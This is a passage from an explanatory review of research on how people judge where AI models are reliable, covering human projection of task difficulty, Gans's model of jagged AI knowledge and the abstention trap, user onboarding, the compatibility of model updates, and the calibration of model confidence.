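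This reversal is weak evidence that cautious users would hand GPT-4 more questions it gets wrong. The gap is only 0.013 and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the strongest models got the fewest wrong. The score also uses people's confidence rather than their decisions. The figures imply that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident about the questions each model got wrong, so they were about as bad at spotting GPT-4's failures as Alpaca's. But a user who required 99% confidence would not delegate at that level.

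### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people make many of these guesses by assuming that a single underlying ability determines how well an AI does across a subject, and that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They call this human projection. It would also explain why, for most pairs of questions, seeing how an AI does on one doesn't change what people expect on the other, since people see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics but not to ability in literature.

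A made-up example shows why mistakes on easy questions and successes on hard ones matter most under this theory. Suppose strong students get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 90% and 20%. A teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the student gets an easy question wrong, the chance that the student is strong falls from 50% to 9%, but a wrong answer to a hard question only lowers it to 33%. A right answer to a hard question raises it to 75%, while a right answer to an easy one raises it only to 52%.

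This reasoning is sound for students, but it misleads people about AI when the questions people find hard are not the ones the AI gets wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% of the problems right, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how difficult the problem was for humans.

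They then paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do and 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. Expectations of ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while expectations of a person fell from about 85% to 30%. Participants were too optimistic about ChatGPT on easy problems and too pessimistic on hard ones.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly. But participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics had a slope almost as gentle, so the gentler slope may partly reflect a belief that machines are better at mathematics.

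Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their prediction for a different, hard one. Successes raised their predictions more when the solved problem was hard, and failures lowered them more when the failed problem was easy. For a problem that 50 percentage points more people got wrong, a success raised predictions by about 8 points more and a failure lowered them by about 4 points less. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that difficulty mattered less after failures because a failure on an easy problem may have seemed less relevant to the hard one participants were predicting.

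### All or nothing

Someone who thinks a single ability determines success at different types of problem will expect an AI that beats people at one type to beat them at the other too. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore predicted that projection would lead people to give an AI all of the work or none of it, even when splitting the work is best.

They set up a case where splitting the problems between people and the AI was best. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems (grade-school level) and 23% of the "green" ones (high-school level), while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. Giving the AI only the green problems would yield 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything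 and 10.1 for giving it nothing.

Half of the participants were shown an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The instructions described Morgan as doing things. The other half were shown a "black box", which the instructions described without reference to a human being. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best split, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

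These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but it did not lead more people to the best split. Many participants in that sample had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so the second version gave the school level of each colour. The reduction in over-adoption is the firmer result because it appeared in both samples.

The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which alone could have made them less likely to give it every problem. But the effect stayed about the same when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. By the end, participants' beliefs about the black box's performance on one colour also had no correlation with their beliefs about the other, which would be expected if they had stopped assuming a single ability. In this experiment, people lost only 1.2 right answers out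 of 20 through over-adoption. The loss would be larger if the AI were much worse than people at the easy problems.

### When a chatbot misses the point

Projection may affect more than judgements of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers. When it fails, it often gives a good answer to a question the user didn't ask. Dreyfuss and Raux asked whether users care how far off the answer is, even when it is useless to them either way.

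In the study, 905 people who were parents or planning to be each saw five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Some participants saw useless answers based on misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, while others saw ones that seemed absurd. For example, when a user asked which car seat to buy, the reasonable misunderstanding led to an answer about where in the car to install it, and the absurd one led to an answer about brands of baby food.

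Absurd answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen absurd mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, but those are only about 6 and 15 people.

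Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the absurd mistakes were no more informative about Dewey's quality than other mistakes, because its software measures similarity between texts differently from how people do. They infer this from how the software works, and did not test whether a system that makes absurd mistakes also makes more mistakes overall. Participants did not know how Dewey worked, so an answer about baby food would be a fair reason for them to doubt that it had understood a question about car seats.

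### Do easy mistakes always cost more?

Experiments on AI for driverless trains support the idea that people judge an AI more harshly for failing at easy tasks. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI try to mark everyone near a railway track. Missing a barely visible person lowered their rating of the AI by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more than that. Danger may explain part of the difference, because people who are hard to see are often farther away, which gives the train more time to brake.

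A later experiment with a generative tool gave a more mixed result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

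The more failures people saw, the less they bid, with averages of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail on hard ones, and the difference could easily have been chance. In a questionnaire, however, people's expectations of how much AI would help them fell more after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones.

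Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's failures match what people expect and how clearly people can see the pattern. In this study the pattern was clear either way, and the researchers made it easier to spot by ordering the diagrams by difficulty. They expect that failures with no visible pattern would put people off more than failures on easy tasks.

Averaging the bids may also have hidden projection or successful learning. The new diagrams ranged roughly evenly from easy to hard. A participant who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones. One who saw it fail on complex diagrams should have done the opposite, but both could have had the same average bid. Comparing bids across difficulty levels would better test what people had learned about where the tool fails.

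Because the researchers planted the errors, this recent experiment doesn't repeat the mathematics experiment with a current model. Its results make it less certain that mistakes on easy tasks generally reduce use, but they leave open whether people expect an AI to fail on the tasks that humans find hard.

### Beliefs carry over between tasks

People may also carry expectations from one type of work to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this with 240 people from Prolific and a simulated AI whose answers they had scripted.

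Each participant used the same AI for ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

People carried part of their estimate of the AI from one task to the next. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. People who thought more highly of the AI were also more likely to delegate to it, so a good experience with pictures could lead someone to hand over grammar questions that the AI usually got wrong.

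Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which is too strict. The same system did all three tasks, and a system that does one thing well may be more likely to do another well, so some carryover would be sensible for a user who knew nothing else. Part of the correlation could also come from some people being optimistic about everything, though a correlation remained after the researchers accounted for individual differences.

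This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most pairs of questions change no beliefs, but they showed people a single answer, while these participants had seen ten. An effect too small to notice after one answer may add up over ten. Participants here also knew that all the answers came from one AI, which may have led them to form a general impression of it.

Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. If only three of the next ten answers are right, the estimate should fall to 50%, but someone who revises half as much as they should would lower it only to 60%. A mistaken expectation carried over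 from another task can therefore persist.

### Does a human-like presentation make this worse?

Developers give assistants names, voices and friendly manners, and critics worry that this will make people trust them too much. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 people in six countries who chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The chatbot had a human name, an informal tone and uneven reply times for some people, was warm and sociable for others, and had both sets of traits or neither for the rest.

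The most human-like version seemed more human to people, and they wrote more to it, but they did not think it more intelligent or competent. In a game with real stakes, they entrusted it with the same amount on average. The effects differed by country. Brazilians reported more trust in more human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with a human name and informal tone.

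This is compatible with the experiment with Morgan and the black box. A human-like presentation can make people assume that an AI is good and bad at the same things as a person without changing average trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could not have detected that assumption, because their participants chatted rather than dividing up tasks that the AI might get wrong.

Removing an assistant's human name and face may not stop users from projecting human qualities onto it. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) found that an AI with a human name and photo seemed noticeably less human when it wrote in a machine-like way, and that wording mattered more than the name or photo. Most assistants are useful partly because they write like people, so a developer who wanted to prevent this projection would have to make them less pleasant to use.

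### Is projection a mistake?

Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is a bias. New users know little about how an AI works or what it was trained on, so what people find hard may be the best guide they have. Users who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would eventually judge the AI more accurately, but they would take longer. Whether projection is a good starting point depends on how well human difficulty predicts a model's errors. It did not predict them in the paper's mathematics problems, but the model tested was from 2023.

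How well people do at a task gives some indication of how well more recent models will do at it. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of language task and language, and found an average rank correlation of 0.52 between their results, or 0.47 for GPT-5. With a correlation of that size, if people do better at one of two tasks, the model will also do better at it about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

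Recent models also tend to do worse on harder versions of the same task. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning problems in Bangla, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell from 96% on easy problems to 69% on hard ones, though the difficulty levels came from the benchmark's design and not from testing people. The agents that OpenAI's researchers use succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

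In other cases, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on tasks that economists use to make experiment participants work for their pay. The models got every addition problem right but did badly at counting zeros, which is less demanding for people. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but models missed them 98% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading, found that models did not reliably struggle with the school test questions that human graders disagreed about.

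A model's familiarity with a topic can matter more than a question's difficulty. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on quiz questions. On the topics where models did worst, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models were close to random guessing at every level. Someone who switches to an easier question after seeing a model fail an expert one on these topics would be little more likely to get a correct answer.

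Projection can also keep people from asking a model for help it could give, because they assume that a task too hard for people is too hard for the model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that went unsolved in all three human attempts.

Projection therefore rests on one reasonable assumption, that a model will make more errors on the harder tasks of a given type, and another that is much less reasonable, that a single ability covers different types of task. People can infer little about a model's arithmetic from its failure to count zeros, or about its ability to read a picture from its arithmetic.

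The second assumption probably leads to more over-reliance now than it did in 2023. The best models rarely fail on easy text questions and often succeed on hard ones, and users who rely on projection take every hard success as evidence of broad ability. Users who see many successes and few absurd mistakes have little reason to suspect that weak areas remain.

In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that developers could train models to prioritize avoiding the mistakes that damage trust most. If this removed easy mistakes everywhere, how hard a task is for people would become a better guide to whether a model will succeed at it. But users would see fewer warnings while failures continued elsewhere if it removed easy mistakes only on the tasks that developers test.

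## Can users learn where a model is dependable?

New users judge where a model is reliable largely by how hard tasks are for people. Experience could correct those judgments, but only for the tasks users try, and only if they find out whether the answers were right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), shows mathematically what users lose by not knowing where a model is weak, and why they may be slow to find out.

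### Known points and gaps

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number, and the answers drift at random along the line. If two tasks are a distance d apart, the difference between their answers has a variance of d. The AI has the right answer at certain points, which fall at random along the line with an average density of λ per unit of length. For a task between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance s from one end is

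s(X − s)/X

In a gap of length X between known points, the error is zero at each end, rises to X/4 in the middle, and averages X/6. Tasks in longer gaps are therefore riskier on average, but the user can't see where the gaps are and has to rely on an overall average.

That average can mislead because of the inspection paradox. Gans imagines a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their walk on the long spans, so the average span beneath them is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who would accept an average of up to 6 metres should stay off this bridge, even though the 5-metre average suggests it is safe.

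When known points fall at random, the effect is larger. The average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. Dividing by 6 gives an expected error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) we would get from the average gap.

Whether this error is acceptable depends on the stakes. Gans assigns a value of 1 to a perfect answer and 0 to doing without the AI. An answer with expected squared error v is worth 1 − v/q, so q is the error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. q is small when mistakes are serious. A user who must accept all of the AI's answers or none should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A firm that relies on a benchmark average over gaps would adopt it if q is at least 1/(6λ). If q is between these two values, the firm adopts a tool that leaves its workers worse off when they accept every answer.

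### More knowledge, same unevenness

Adding known points reduces the error, but the gaps stay just as uneven if the new points also fall at random. Halving the distances between the bridge's pylons gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of their walk on the long ones. The placement of new pylons can matter more than their number, as a few variations on the bridge show.

| Spans in each section of the bridge (metres) | Average span | Average span beneath a walker |
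|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 1, 4 (pylons twice as close) | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 2, 4, 4 (one pylon added to the long span) | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1, 1, 8 (one pylon added to the short span) | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The last two bridges have the same average span, so a benchmark that counted every gap equally would score them the same, although one is much better to walk on. Gans argues that such benchmarks give developers little reason to fill the longest gaps.

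This would explain why surprising failures continue while average scores rise. It doesn't prove that they must continue, because the result depends on new knowledge being added at random, and developers who look for failures and train on them are adding knowledge where the gaps are large.

### Learning the map, and why caution gets in the way

A user who could see the expected error on each task would use the AI only where that error was below q, and so could benefit from a tool that isn't worth using blind. If q is 1/(6λ), half of what blind use requires, handing over every task would lose an average of 1 per task, as much as a perfect tool would gain. By Gans's formulas, a user who could see the expected errors would hand over about 35% of tasks and gain 0.18 per task, averaged over all tasks, including those they kept.

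Real users have to learn where the errors are by checking answers. In Gans's model, they also learn something about similar tasks from each check, so the speed of learning depends on how many ways tasks can differ. Gans derives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of checks. In one version of the model, where reliability changes fairly smoothly from task to task, halving this bound takes roughly 4 times as many checks if tasks vary in two ways and 64 times as many if they vary in ten. Someone who uses an assistant for one standard form can therefore learn where it makes errors much sooner than someone who uses it for many kinds of task. Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", but an upper bound on uncertainty doesn't rule out faster learning.

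The bound also assumes that users deliberately test the tasks they are least sure about. Cautious users instead avoid tasks they consider risky, so they get no evidence about them. A user who wrongly trusts a model with contracts and checks its work will eventually find an error, but a user who wrongly distrusts it won't give it contracts and so won't discover the mistake. A new version could become excellent at contracts without these users noticing. Gans calls this the "abstention trap", and it leads to under-reliance.

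Users can still discover some improvements gradually. If a model gets better at tasks they already delegate, they may try similar ones, and success with those can encourage them to try less similar ones. But they won't discover an improvement on very different tasks unless they experiment.

### Do people bring tasks evenly?

The doubling of expected error depends on tasks falling evenly along the line. But users can choose what to ask, and they may favor tasks where earlier answers were good or popular subjects with plenty of training data. Gans notes that the density of known points could vary along the line, but leaves this as an extension.

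A made-up case shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Known points fall at random within each half of the line, with nine per unit of length in one half and one per unit in the other.

| How the error is averaged | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Over gaps, each counted once | 0.033 |
| Over tasks spread evenly along the line | 0.185 |
| Over tasks with 90% in the well-covered half | 0.067 |
| Over tasks all in the well-covered half | 0.037 |

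The error is more than five times the average over gaps when tasks fall evenly, and exactly twice that average when people bring tasks in proportion to what the AI knows. Some penalty remains in the second case because users who know which half is better covered still can't see the individual gaps. The penalty nearly disappears if they stay entirely in the well-covered half.

So the factor of two doesn't estimate what real users experience. An employee who has to process whatever arrives has less choice of questions than a hobbyist. Benchmarks can also be too pessimistic. For example, Google's benchmark of easy questions, *Humanity's First Exam*, kept only questions based on ones that a model had failed.

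Gans recommends weighting each category of a benchmark by how often it comes up in actual use, which can correct an average that is too high or too low for a particular user. If a model scores 98% on summarizing contracts and 80% on reading charts, its plain average is 89%. For a lawyer whose requests are nine-tenths summaries and one-tenth charts, the weighted score is 96.2%. The lawyer still needs the separate scores to decide which answers to check.

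### Can someone else supply the map?

If learning from experience is slow, researchers could find a model's weak areas and teach them to users. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this with software that looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words. In the lessons, participants try an example from each group and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description and see how well people and the AI do on such cases.

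In the first test, people tried to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image-recognition system. Working alone, people and the system each got about 79% right. People using the system got 77.2% right without the lessons and 82.6% with them. Each condition had 50 participants.

The lessons made no difference in a second test, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with advice from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People working without the AI got only 52.8% right, so even those who learned to recognize a weak area often couldn't give a better answer. The group without lessons had also read a card describing the AI's accuracy overall and on particular kinds of question, so the experiment measured only what the lessons added to the card.

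Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the second test had measured the wrong thing. They used the same descriptions of GPT-3.5's weak areas, but asked people whether they would use the AI for each question rather than to answer it themselves. Of 20 participants, 18 predicted the model's failures better after the lessons. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because participants saw the same questions before and after the lessons and no comparison group repeated them without lessons.

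The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to apply descriptions to questions they didn't fit. A list of weak areas helps only if users can tell whether their task falls into one of them.

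Better models may also have fewer weak areas that users can be taught to avoid. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. Most of GPT-4o's errors were on skills where it was usually right, so a rule against using it for a whole skill would have prevented few of them. Both models are old, but teaching users where a model fails should get harder as failures become rarer and large weak areas disappear.

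Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes showing people where a model is dependable when they are about to delegate a task. The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. Gu grouped the requests into 30 types by meaning and calculated how often each model won within each type. A system using these figures would show the user which type it has assigned to a request, let the user correct it, and recommend the model with the best record for that type. If comparisons of that type often end in ties, which Gu treats as a sign of risk, the system would add safeguards, such as having a second model check the work.

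Gu tested the idea without users, by predicting which model would win a comparison. Knowing the type of request improved the predictions, so the types contain some information about where a model is reliable. But a win rate only shows which model people preferred. The best model for a type of task may still be wrong too often to use unchecked, and a tie can mean that both answers are excellent or that both are useless. The comparisons also cover only single requests, so they are weak evidence of how an agent will perform over a long run.

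### How many trials does it take?

Users can also build a private test set from past work for which they already know the right answers. The test then reflects the mix of tasks they actually do, and if they have never published the material, developers are unlikely to have trained on it. Because mistakes on the test do no harm, users can include tasks they would be afraid to delegate and learn how well the model does them.

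Users have difficulty learning where a model is dependable because they need many tasks to do so. With the costs used earlier, a $30 check prevents an expected loss of $80 if a model is right 95% of the time, but only $16 if it is right 99% of the time. To decide whether to stop checking, a user therefore has to tell whether the model is right 95% or 99% of the time.

Twenty trials are too few to tell whether a model is right 99% of the time or only 95%, because a 95% model will get all 20 right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Requiring 59 correct answers in a row brings the 95% model's chance of passing below 5%, but a 99% model would then fail 45% of the time. Keeping both the 95% model's chance of passing and the 99% model's chance of failing below 5% takes 181 trials, with no more than four errors allowed.

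Someone who does five tasks of a given type each week would need more than eight months to collect 181 of them, and would have to start again for each other type. The tasks must also be different, because running one task 181 times shows how consistent the model is on that task, but not how often it will succeed on others of the same type.

Large differences show up much faster. On tasks from OpenAI's researchers, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing serving code. If a user tried one of these kinds of task ten times and took six or more successes as a sign of the higher rate, the chance of mistaking either rate for the other would be less than 5%. People can therefore learn from ordinary use which kinds of work a model often fails at, provided they try them. They are much less likely to learn this way when a good model has become reliable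 enough to leave unchecked.

### When the model changes

A user who has learned where a model fails may have to relearn this when the developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions for them.

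They tested this with an online game in which workers sorted objects as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

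Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the errors after the update fell within the old pattern. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players earned more than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and they did worse than if it had never improved. Their results stabilized once they had learned the new pattern.

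Players who keep relying on what they learned before an update can earn much less. A player who knew the original pattern perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per round. If all of the errors after the update fell outside that pattern, the same player following the same rule would earn 0.2 cents, even though Marvin was now more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained simple prediction programs on 5,000 examples instead of 200, compatibility was as low as 40%, although the new versions were better overall. They could raise compatibility by penalizing new errors during training, and the first increases reduced accuracy only slightly.

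Updates to language models seem to be far more compatible than that, but they still introduce *negative flips*, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured these flips in judgements of whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but got 5.7% of the older model's correct judgements wrong. The rate also depended on the prompt. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, it was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation that would appear even if the same model answered twice.

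Updates can also change things that users never thought to ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on many requirements for their output. Updates usually left performance about the same or improved it, but made it worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. One early update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Users who had come to expect this format would have had no reason to ask for it in their prompts.

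A negative flip rate matters more when the flips are concentrated in one type of work. If an update introduces errors on 2% of all tasks, spread evenly, a user's sense of the model's strengths remains roughly right. If those errors all fall in one type of work that makes up a tenth of the tasks, reliability there drops by 20 percentage points, even if the overall average has risen. Predicting which answers will change is also difficult. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in the models' behaviour on tasks that included mathematics problems, and found none that worked everywhere.

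Gans's account of the abstention trap assumes that a new version is never worse at any task, which conflicts with these findings. He assumes this to show that users can miss improvements even when updates carry no risk. Real updates make some answers worse, so users have to recheck the work they already delegate and try the work they have been avoiding.

A private test set helps with both, because users can run the same tasks on each new version and see which results have changed. Even a small set can reveal a large drop. If a model's reliability on some type of task has fallen to 60%, it has less than a 5% chance of getting six out of six right. A fall from 99% to 95% is much harder to detect, and the developer may release another version before the user has enough results to notice it.

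## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Users could avoid much of this trial and error if models flagged their own doubtful answers. A model can attach a figure such as "80% sure" to each answer, and the user can then check only the answers with low figures. Whether this works depends on two properties of the figures, and a model can have either one without the other. *Model calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure". *Discrimination* is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones.

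### Calibration and discrimination

In this made-up example, three models each answer ten questions and get eight right.

| Model | Confidence on its eight right answers | Confidence on its two wrong answers | Average confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all | 80% on both | 80% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 99% on all | 90% on both | 97.2% | 1.00 | 0.162 |
| C | 100% on six, 50% on two | 50% on both | 80% | 0.875 | 0.100 |

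Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed that its errors come at 90% confidence could find both with two checks. Model C is calibrated and narrows the search, since both errors are among the four answers it marks 50%. With the costs used earlier, checking an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being right is below about 98%. Model A's user should therefore check all ten answers, while Model C's user should check only the four marked 50%.

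The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus the share of right answers, which is zero for Models A and C and 17.2 percentage points for Model B. But overconfidence on hard questions can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and measuring the gap in each:

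ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |average confidence in bin b − share right in bin b|

Here n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. But the score combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy, so Models A and B get almost the same score despite having opposite faults.

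Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A user with a record of past answers can work out how often Model B is right at each confidence level and replace its figures with those rates. This doesn't help with Model A, which gives every answer 80%, because every answer would still get the same number.

### Where confidence figures come from

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. For longer answers, researchers multiply or average the token probabilities. This takes little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) notes that companies often withhold them from customers. Token probabilities also measure how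 likely a wording is rather than whether it is true. If a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", it can have a low confidence score on a question it always gets right.

A user can ask any model how confident it is in a single request, but the figure it gives may partly reflect how the user phrased the question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an external measure of GPT-4o's confidence predicted both when the model was wrong and when it declined to answer. The measure predicted declining about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as question difficulty. The paper treats the confidence a model states in words as a second, partly independent reading. A model may therefore contain useful information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't fully convey.

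A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer tends to make up something different each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a low-compute version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent, and gave no answer if they weren't. This takes three requests per question instead of one. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

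That is a good tradeoff for most users, but a quarter of the answers GPT-5 did give were wrong. Repeated sampling can't detect a false answer that a model gives every time.

Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small program that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to predict whether the answer is correct. A probe takes little compute to run. Building one requires access to the model's internals and many questions with known answers, so it is an option for developers and users of open models. A probe can fail on questions unlike its training questions.

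### What training does to confidence

Work in 2022 by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues showed that models could give calibrated confidence figures if researchers asked in the right way (summarized by ffrench-Constant and colleagues). The first stage of training, *pretraining*, helps explain this. A model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a model gives 90% to yes-or-no predictions that come true 70% of the time, its average loss is 0.76. Giving them 70% instead would lower the loss to 0.61. Training therefore pushes the probabilities toward the true frequencies.

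Training after the pretraining stage can make a model less well calibrated. In 2023, OpenAI published charts of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but it was much less so after reinforcement learning, which included training on human preferences. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reprinted the charts.

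Some of this loss of calibration comes from changes that help users. A pretrained model that has never seen a person's birthday will still complete a sentence about it with a date. An assistant that says "I don't know" departs from the patterns in its training text, but the user is better off. On a multiple-choice test, though, both models have to pick a letter, so worse calibration only makes their confidence less informative.

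Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers and nothing else can also harm calibration, because it doesn't penalize a model for guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and the squared error of the confidence counts against it, a model with a true chance p of being right that states a confidence q can expect

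p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The model's expected reward is highest, at p², when its stated confidence q equals p, its true chance of being right. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by becoming more likely to be right. In the experiments, accuracy and calibration both improved, so training models to reason does not have to make them poorly calibrated.

### How well calibrated are current models?

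*ConfidenceBench* tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required careful arithmetic or picturing a physical scene. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

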